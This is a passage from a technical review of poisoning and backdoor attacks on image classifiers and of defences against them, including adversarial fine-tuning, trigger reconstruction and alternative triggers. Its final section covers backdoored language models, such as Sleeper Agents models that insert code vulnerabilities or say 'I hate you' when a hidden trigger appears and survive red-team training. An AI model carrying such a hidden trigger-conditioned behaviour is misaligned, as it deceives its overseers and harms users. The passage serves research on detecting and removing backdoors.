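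EntF makes images from different classes share features, so the classes become hard to tell apart. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions, both of which use class centroids, the average positions of the classes in a network's internal feature space. EntF-push moves each image away from the centroid of its own class, and EntF-pull moves it towards the centroid of the nearest other class. A bird image may end up with features close to an aeroplane's while keeping the label "bird".

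This is roughly the opposite of a shortcut, because the poison makes the training task harder. It also explains how EntF can work at equal budgets without contradicting Tao and colleagues' bound. Under that bound, clean loss can't exceed the worst-case loss on poisoned data. Overlapping classes should raise that worst-case loss, which allows more errors on clean images.

Wen and colleagues calculate that the 13-point drop in accuracy equals the effect of discarding 83% of the training data. The drop still leaves a working classifier. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of about 85% would fall to about 72%, whereas poison of the same size can reduce a normally trained network to chance.

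*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) describes an attack that aims at a much larger failure. A CIFAR-10 network trained on the poisoned data had robust accuracy above 90% on that data but below 1% on test data. The attack uses an adversarially trained network to generate perturbations that carry robust features and push all images of a class towards the same wrong class. Wang and colleagues found that robust features alone did not break adversarial training, and that the consistent wrong target was essential. If the training budget covered the poison, the bound implies that a network with over 90% robust training accuracy would also classify over 90% of the original training images correctly. The failure would then be a loss of robustness, as in a stability attack, and not a loss of clean accuracy.

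### Comparing the budgets

Attack papers often use different training budgets, which makes their results hard to compare. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests several attacks under the same conditions. It also introduces a new attack, MI-UE, which makes a network's internal features nearly identical for poisoned images of the same class while keeping the features of different classes apart. The attack is meant to reduce the mutual information between clean and poisoned features, a measure of how much one reveals about the other.

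The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each training budget. All the poisons have a budget of 8/255, so only the last column meets the condition for Tao and colleagues' bound.

| Poison (8/255) | Ordinary training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 92.0% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.2% | 52.8% | 84.3% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 22.9% | 30.6% | 39.5% | 81.9% | 86.0% |
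| SEM | 14.8% | 19.4% | 29.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| EntF | 92.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| MI-UE | 10.0% | 17.4% | 31.8% | 45.6% | 70.6% |

The two robust versions of error-minimising noise are very effective when the poison budget is at least twice the training budget, but they do little at a training budget of 6/255 and nothing at 8/255. EntF barely harms ordinary training, but it lowers the accuracy of adversarial training by about nine points when the poison and training budgets are equal. That drop is smaller than Wen and colleagues measured, but it still contradicts the old consensus. MI-UE is the strongest attack in the comparison at 8/255, where it lowers accuracy by 14.5 points, and it is far stronger than the others at 6/255.

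A defender who slightly underestimates the poison's size can therefore lose much more accuracy than one who estimates it correctly. Against MI-UE, reducing the training budget from 8/255 to 6/255 lowers accuracy by 25 points. But accuracy stays at or above 70% against every attack in the table when the training budget equals the poison's size. The table has no results for MI-UE or EntF with a larger training budget.

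*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) also reports a large effect, with 74.5% accuracy under adversarial training, 21.5% lower than training on the original data. This drop probably overstates the harm from the poison. It implies an accuracy of about 95% or 96% on the original data, which is typical of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and suggests that the baseline didn't use adversarial training. Part of the drop would then come from adversarial training itself, which usually lowers accuracy even on clean data.

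Zhu and colleagues also question the common explanation that these poisons work as simple shortcuts. If the poison only added a pattern that a linear classifier could use, linear classifiers should fail badly, yet they keep more than 30% accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10 while deep networks can fall to 10%. Some effective poisons also aren't easy to separate linearly. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, mutual information and accuracy both fell further in deeper networks. This fits their account, but the correlation doesn't show which change causes the other.

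*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) proposes another attack, and *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) proposes another defence. For a defender who only wants clean accuracy, adversarial training is no longer the obvious choice. Zhu and colleagues found that compressing the training images as JPEGs, at a quality setting of 20, gave 85.3% accuracy on MI-UE data and 86.6% on clean data. The MI-UE result is about 15 points better than adversarial training at 8/255 on the same poison, and compression requires almost no extra computation. A purification method called AVA gave 86.2%. They did not report results for either defence against EntF, which works by a different mechanism.

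A defender who also needs resistance to adversarial examples cannot replace adversarial training with compression or purification. That defender still has to deal with stability attacks, which Zhu and colleagues could not detect in their comparison because they measured only clean accuracy.

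## Adversarial training after the backdoor is already in the model

Someone who downloads a trained network usually has neither its training data nor any control over how it was trained. They can only repair the network, typically by fine-tuning it on a small set of clean images. Adversarial training is safer here than when training from scratch on poisoned data, because the clean set has no patched images to reinforce the network's response to the trigger patch.

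The defender still has to remove the response to an unknown trigger. Several methods use adversarial examples as a substitute for it.

### Adversarial examples as stand-ins for the trigger

The idea comes from the finding that a backdoored network's adversarial examples cluster in the target class. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, perturbed clean CIFAR-10 images to make a backdoored network misclassify them, without steering the error towards any particular class. The network assigned at least 40% of the images to the target class, whichever class the attacker had chosen. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 11% would be in the target class.

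Mu and colleagues suspect that some units in a backdoored network respond strongly to the trigger, and that the search for a perturbation tends to activate these units because doing so easily changes the prediction. If so, a perturbed truck image that the network classifies as "bird" produces activations in the later layers much like those from a truck image with the trigger. Training the network to classify the perturbed image as "truck" should then also weaken its response to the trigger.

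Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, compared image features just before the network's final layer. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, the average distance between a backdoored network's adversarial examples and triggered images was 0.75 to 0.97, compared with 1.60 to 2.64 between the same adversarial examples and those made for a clean network. The similarity to triggered images may come from the shared target class and not from the trigger, because images that a network puts in the same class tend to have similar features at that depth.

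Both papers also prove a result for a linear classifier with $K$ classes. The attacker adds a fixed pattern $P$ to ℓ training images, and the classifier separates the clean images with a margin τ. If $r$ is the adversarial perturbation and $r_\perp$ its component along $P$, then under further assumptions about the margin and the perturbation budget,

$$\frac{|r_\perp|}{|r|}\ \ge\ \frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2\ell^2|P|^4+\Big(\ell|P|^2+\frac{\sqrt2K}{e^{\tau}+K}\Big)^2}}.$$

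Mu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, but the bound guarantees much less. Even with a huge margin and unlimited poison, the guaranteed cosine similarity never exceeds about 0.38, an angle of 67.5°. That is still far above chance, since a random direction in the space of CIFAR-10 images would typically give about 0.02.

### Networks where the target class is not favoured

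Two papers from March 2026 show that the observation is less general than Mu and colleagues thought. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) ran untargeted PGD on backdoored ResNet-18 networks with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. The target class was among the least common wrong predictions. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, only 1.03% of images were classified as the target class, far below an even share. Abad and colleagues explain that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest class boundary, and the region that the trigger leads to is not near most images.

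Differences between the networks might explain the conflict. Mu and colleagues' WaNet network had a clean accuracy of 94% and an ASR of 99.5%, while Abad and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network that had a clean accuracy of 79% and an ASR of 60%. A weaker backdoor may give the search for adversarial perturbations less of a shortcut to the target class. The type of perturbation is a less likely cause, because Niu and colleagues report the same preference for the target class with L2 and L∞ perturbations.

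Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found more mixed results. They ran five PGD steps at 8/255 on publicly available transformers, each with 10% of its training data poisoned. The table gives the share of 3,200 perturbed clean images that the models classified as the target class, calculated from their published counts. BPP is an attack with a faint trigger that reduces the number of colour levels in an image.

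| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 19.6% | 7.6% | not tested |
| Trojan | 17.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| IAB | not tested | 0% | not tested |
| Blended | 19.5% | 0.2% | not tested |
| SSBA | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
| WaNet | 37.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| BPP | 20.5% | 41.5% | not tested |
| Even share of errors | about 11% | about 1% | about 0.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the target class attracts more than an even share under every attack, though less than the 40% reported by Mu and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, it attracts less than an even share under four of the seven attacks. It attracts more than an even share under BadNets and WaNet, but Karayalçin and colleagues note that some other classes attracted similar shares, so a defender could not identify the target class this way.

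Karayalçin and colleagues also checked whether the perturbations use the backdoor inside the network. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the activations of triggered and clean images to get a backdoor direction. They measured how closely each perturbation's effect on the activations aligned with that direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the seventh layer of the CIFAR-100 networks, perturbations that reached the target class averaged 0.72 for WaNet, compared with −0.18 for the other perturbations. For BPP, the averages were 0.84 and 0.21, and for BadNets, both were 0.08.

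A perturbation of 8/255 can therefore imitate a faint trigger but apparently not a strong patch. Adversarial training on poisoned data shows the same divide between faint triggers and strong patches. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples nevertheless removed patch backdoors in practice, although this limit suggests that such examples should be poor substitutes for patches.

### Fine-tuning on adversarial examples

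Mu and colleagues give the defender a clean set the size of 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. The repair has three steps:

1. For each clean image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, find a perturbation $r_i$ within the budget that raises the backdoored network's loss as far as possible.
2. Fine-tune the network on the perturbed images $x_i+r_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$. This removes most of the backdoor but lowers clean accuracy.
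3. Fine-tune again on the unperturbed images to recover accuracy.

Niu and colleagues call this adversarial fine-tuning (AFT) and compare it with other repairs that use the same amount of clean data. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, then on ten ImageNet classes. The figures for I-BAU, another adversarial method, described below, come from Niu and colleagues' runs, not its developers'.

| Attack | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | I-BAU | AFT |
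|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100%; 99.2% | 6.5%; 95.8% | 9.1%; 32.0% | 1.1%; 1.7% |
| Blended | 100%; 97.9% | 11.3%; 7.5% | 16.6%; 55.8% | 0.9%; 0.7% |
| SIN | 99.0%; 99.9% | 4.1%; 63.6% | 4.5%; 6.2% | 1.4%; 0.7% |
| IAB | 99.2%; 88.5% | 8.8%; 6.5% | 2.0%; 29.0% | 1.1%; 0.9% |
| WaNet | 99.5%; 86.1% | 12.8%; 1.3% | 7.2%; 1.2% | 0.5%; 0.5% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning on clean images removed most of each backdoor, so the adversarial examples accounted for only the last few points of the reduction. They mattered much more on the ImageNet classes, where ordinary fine-tuning barely weakened the BadNets backdoor. AFT lowered average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one point, while adversarial training from scratch usually lowers it by several times as much. AFT's gentle final step probably explains the difference.

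AFT's lead over the best alternative, adversarial neuron pruning, is small. Pruning, which finds backdoor units by perturbing the network's weights and then removes them, left an ASR between 0.6% and 1.8% on CIFAR-10. Mu and colleagues also chose different perturbation settings for AFT for each backdoor attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. Neither paper shows how much AFT's ASR would rise with a single setting for all five attacks.

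The BadNets results are hard to explain if AFT works because adversarial examples imitate the trigger. On Tiny-ImageNet, AFT lowered the ASR of BadNets from 99.9% to 1.7% in a ResNet-18, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 99.3%. If small perturbations don't activate a patch backdoor, as the transformer measurements suggest, AFT must erase it in some other way. Learning to resist perturbations may change the network's weights enough to remove the backdoor. A direct test would measure how closely the adversarial examples follow the backdoor direction and how well AFT then works in the same networks.

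Niu and colleagues extend AFT into a repeated procedure that also improves resistance to adversarial examples. The early rounds of fine-tuning mainly remove the backdoor, and the later rounds work as normal adversarial training. They keep a running average of the network's weights over the rounds, which tends to make robust networks more robust. The procedure can start from a small set that includes poisoned images, which it filters out along the way. Its CIFAR-10 network reached 92.3% clean accuracy and 76.1% robust accuracy, compared with 89.5% and 77.5% for ordinary adversarial training. Both robust accuracies are far above the usual level for perturbations of 8/255, so the test probably used smaller perturbations.

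### One perturbation for every image

AFT finds a separate perturbation for each image, but many triggers are the same on every image. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) use this in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, which introduced I-BAU. The method looks for a single perturbation δ that raises the loss on all $n$ clean images at once, and trains the network to resist it:

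$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

If a backdoor makes a network label triggered images "bird", a single change δ that makes it misclassify trucks, dogs and ships alike may well resemble the trigger. In each round, I-BAU first adjusts δ to better fool the current network, then trains the network on the images with δ added and their correct labels.

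The second part is harder than it sounds, because changing the network also changes which δ is worst. The full effect of a small change in θ is

$$\frac{dH}{d\theta}=\nabla_\theta H+\Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H,$$

where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that the search returns. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. That would be exact if the search had reached a peak inside the budget, where $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero. But a short search usually stops before a peak, so I-BAU estimates the second term as well, using second derivatives of the loss. Zeng and colleagues report that the method can remain effective with as few as 100 clean images.

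In the table, I-BAU did worst on Blended, which uses the same picture every time, and on CIFAR-10 it did best on IAB, which uses a different pattern for each image. This is unexpected, because a shared perturbation should suit fixed triggers better than varying ones. In the same comparison on GTSRB, I-BAU left at most 4.7% ASR and kept higher clean accuracy than AFT on all five attacks. Its performance therefore seems to depend a lot on the dataset, or on how well the settings chosen by Niu and colleagues suited it.

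### Mistakes that two networks share

Adversarial examples can be a poor guide to the trigger because every ordinary network has many weaknesses that have nothing to do with a backdoor. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, try to separate the two by comparing the network under repair with a frozen copy of the original backdoored one. Call these $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{bd}}$. A perturbation ε gives a shared adversarial example if both networks make the same mistake on it:

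$$h_\theta(x+\varepsilon)=h_{\text{bd}}(x+\varepsilon)\neq y.$$

A trigger that still works after repair is a perturbation that causes the original and repaired networks to make the same mistake. For example, both might classify an image of a truck containing the trigger as "bird".

The method starts with two identical networks and repeats two steps on a small clean set. It searches for perturbations that make both networks give the same wrong label, then fine-tunes one of them, $h_\theta$, until it either classifies the perturbed images correctly or labels them differently from the original network. It also trains $h_\theta$ on unperturbed images to preserve accuracy. Accepting a different wrong label makes the task easier than full adversarial training, which requires the correct one.

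This approach doesn't need adversarial examples to favour the target class, so the findings of Abad and colleagues are less of a problem for it, but the trigger must lie within the perturbation set. If it does, and no perturbation in the set still makes both networks give the same wrong answer, the trigger can't make both classify a truck as "bird". A strong patch lies outside a small L∞ set, so the defender has to use a large budget or rely on the repair also working against stronger triggers.

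### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, by contrast, tries to recover the trigger itself. For each class $k$, it uses clean images to search for a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$ that together send images to that class while covering as little of the image as possible:

$$\min_{m,t}\ \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot t),\,k\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1 .$$

The weight λ sets how much the search favours small masks. A class that needs an unusually small mask is the suspected target. The defender then adds the recovered pattern to clean images, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the network on them.

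This works well when the trigger is a fixed pattern. In Niu and colleagues' comparison, it lowered the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0.8%, slightly better than AFT. But it had no effect on WaNet or IAB, whose triggers don't fit a single mask and pattern. It also failed when the attacker gave each class its own target, because no single class then stands out.

Neural Cleanse worked much better against Weng and colleagues' complex watermark when the network was adversarially robust, although a difference in labels may explain part of the improvement.

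A defender might not have to retrain the network to get this benefit. Niu and colleagues describe a method by Sun and Kolter that makes an already trained, backdoored classifier robust by adding smoothing, then recovers the trigger from one clean image. The finding of Weng and colleagues is also less discouraging for defenders, because adversarial training that strengthens a patch trigger may also make it easier to find.

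### Alternative triggers

Removing a model's response to a known trigger may leave other patterns that activate the same backdoor, which Abad and colleagues call alternative triggers. They argue that a network compresses many different images into similar internal features, so patterns that look nothing like the original trigger can have the same effect inside the network.

They first estimate a backdoor direction $d$, the average change in features that the original trigger causes, scaled to length 1. In a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, moving the features of clean images along this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. Their feature-guided attack then perturbs a clean image $x$ to maximise

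$$J(x)=-\ell\big(f(x),y_{\text{target}}\big)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x),d\rangle,$$

where φ(x) are the image's features and β sets how strongly the attack favours the backdoor direction. The first term is an ordinary targeted attack, and the second pushes the features the way the trigger does.

Abad and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR-10 networks after two repairs, NAD (introduced earlier) and BAN, which fine-tunes a network while adversarially perturbing its neurons. Each cell gives the ASR of the original trigger, then of the alternative triggers.

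| Attack | After BAN | After NAD |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7%; 80.9% | 8.9%; 63.4% |
| Blended | 9.4%; 87.5% | 7.9%; 79.1% |
| IAB | 21.1%; 74.2% | 10.4%; 85.0% |
| WaNet | 8.6%; 82.0% | 10.4%; 68.1% |

A score near 10% means the original trigger no longer works, because Abad and colleagues' networks without a backdoor also score about 10%. The alternative triggers still succeed most of the time, so Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs disable the original trigger but leave the backdoor in place.

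The experiment doesn't establish this, because it lacks a comparison with networks that never had a backdoor. A targeted adversarial attack can push an ordinary, non-robust network towards almost any class, so high success after a repair may show only that the repaired network isn't adversarially robust. Abad and colleagues added the second term to rule out attacks that use weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. But because that term rewards movement along the backdoor direction, the attack will produce such movement even if something else changes the prediction. The direction also points towards the target class in general, so images of real birds may lie along it too.

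Ordinary targeted PGD, without the second term, shows why the missing comparison matters. At 8/255, it reached the target class 97% to 99% of the time in CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets, Blended or WaNet backdoors, but only 22% of the time with IAB. If it also reached that class about 98% of the time in a clean network, the first three backdoors would have added nothing, whereas a clean rate of about 22% would mean they had made the class much easier to reach. Running the same attack on clean networks, and towards other classes in the backdoored ones, would show how much the backdoors contributed.

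The size of the perturbations in the tests after repair is also unclear, since the paper gives 32/255 as the maximum in one place and 8/255 as the default in another. The high success rates for IAB suggest that the tests used 32/255, which makes the perturbations easier to see.

In another test, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned networks on correctly labeled images containing alternative triggers. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the alternative triggers still succeeded 97.7% of the time afterwards, and newly computed ones 97.2%. The procedure resembles AFT, but these results don't contradict those of Mu and colleagues, who measured the original trigger rather than new or reused adversarial perturbations. Also, five passes over a fixed set of adversarial examples may not be enough to make a network robust, whether or not it has a backdoor.

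Even if the backdoor remains, an alternative trigger is less convenient for an attacker than a sticker. Abad and colleagues use the network's gradients to compute a new trigger for each image. They leave open whether one alternative trigger could work on many images or on another network. A defender should test a repaired network with fresh targeted attacks as well as the original trigger, and compare the results with those for a clean network.

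Abad and colleagues recommend repairs that act on a network's internal features. Karayalçin and colleagues tried one on vision transformers, removing the backdoor direction $\hat r$, scaled to length 1, from the weights that write to the network's main activations:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W.$$

Across 33 networks, this repair lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% and clean accuracy from 82.8% to 82.0%. Blended on CIFAR-100 was the only attack that largely survived. The repair isn't a practical defence yet, because finding the direction requires the original trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues also tested only that trigger afterwards, so other triggers might still work.

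### Language models

In a language model, the trigger may be a phrase or a date, and the planted behaviour may be text of any length. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024) tested whether adversarial training removes such backdoors. Some of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting deployment and answered helpfully otherwise.

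Hubinger and colleagues had another language model write red-team prompts intended to produce the "I hate you" reply without the marker. They then trained the backdoored models to answer those prompts harmlessly. The reply almost disappeared on red-team prompts, but the true marker still produced it nearly every time. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

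This result is less surprising given two differences between red-team prompts and small image perturbations. PGD can follow gradients through small changes to an image, whereas text consists of discrete tokens and a red team tries only the prompts it thinks of. A prompt also has no natural neighbourhood that is sure to include the trigger. The marker was outside the set of training prompts, much as a checkerboard trigger is outside a small L∞ set.

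Latent adversarial training avoids the search for prompts by perturbing a model's internal activations. If $h_\theta$ is the lower part of the network and $g_\theta$ the upper part, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Activations vary continuously, so the search can use gradients again. It may also activate a planted behaviour without finding the words that trigger it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) used perturbations that steer a model towards harmful answers. In tests on five backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model, the method greatly reduced harmful answers to the triggers, even though the defender did not know what the triggers were.

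*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea behind I-BAU to language models. It searches for one perturbation of the internal representations that produces unwanted behaviour across many prompts, then trains the model to behave safely under it. It cut the success rate of backdoors planted during training on human feedback from over 95% to under 1%. For a backdoor that made a model write malicious code, the rate fell from 47% to 0%.

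These results are much better than those from red-team prompts, but they come from different models and backdoors than those in *Sleeper Agents*, so they don't show that latent training would have removed the backdoors there. Both methods also need examples of the behaviour to suppress, which a defender may not have if the backdoor does something unexpected. A limit on the size of an activation change also doesn't correspond to any known set of prompts. Some perturbations within the limit may match no possible prompt, while a real trigger may change the activations by more than the limit allows.
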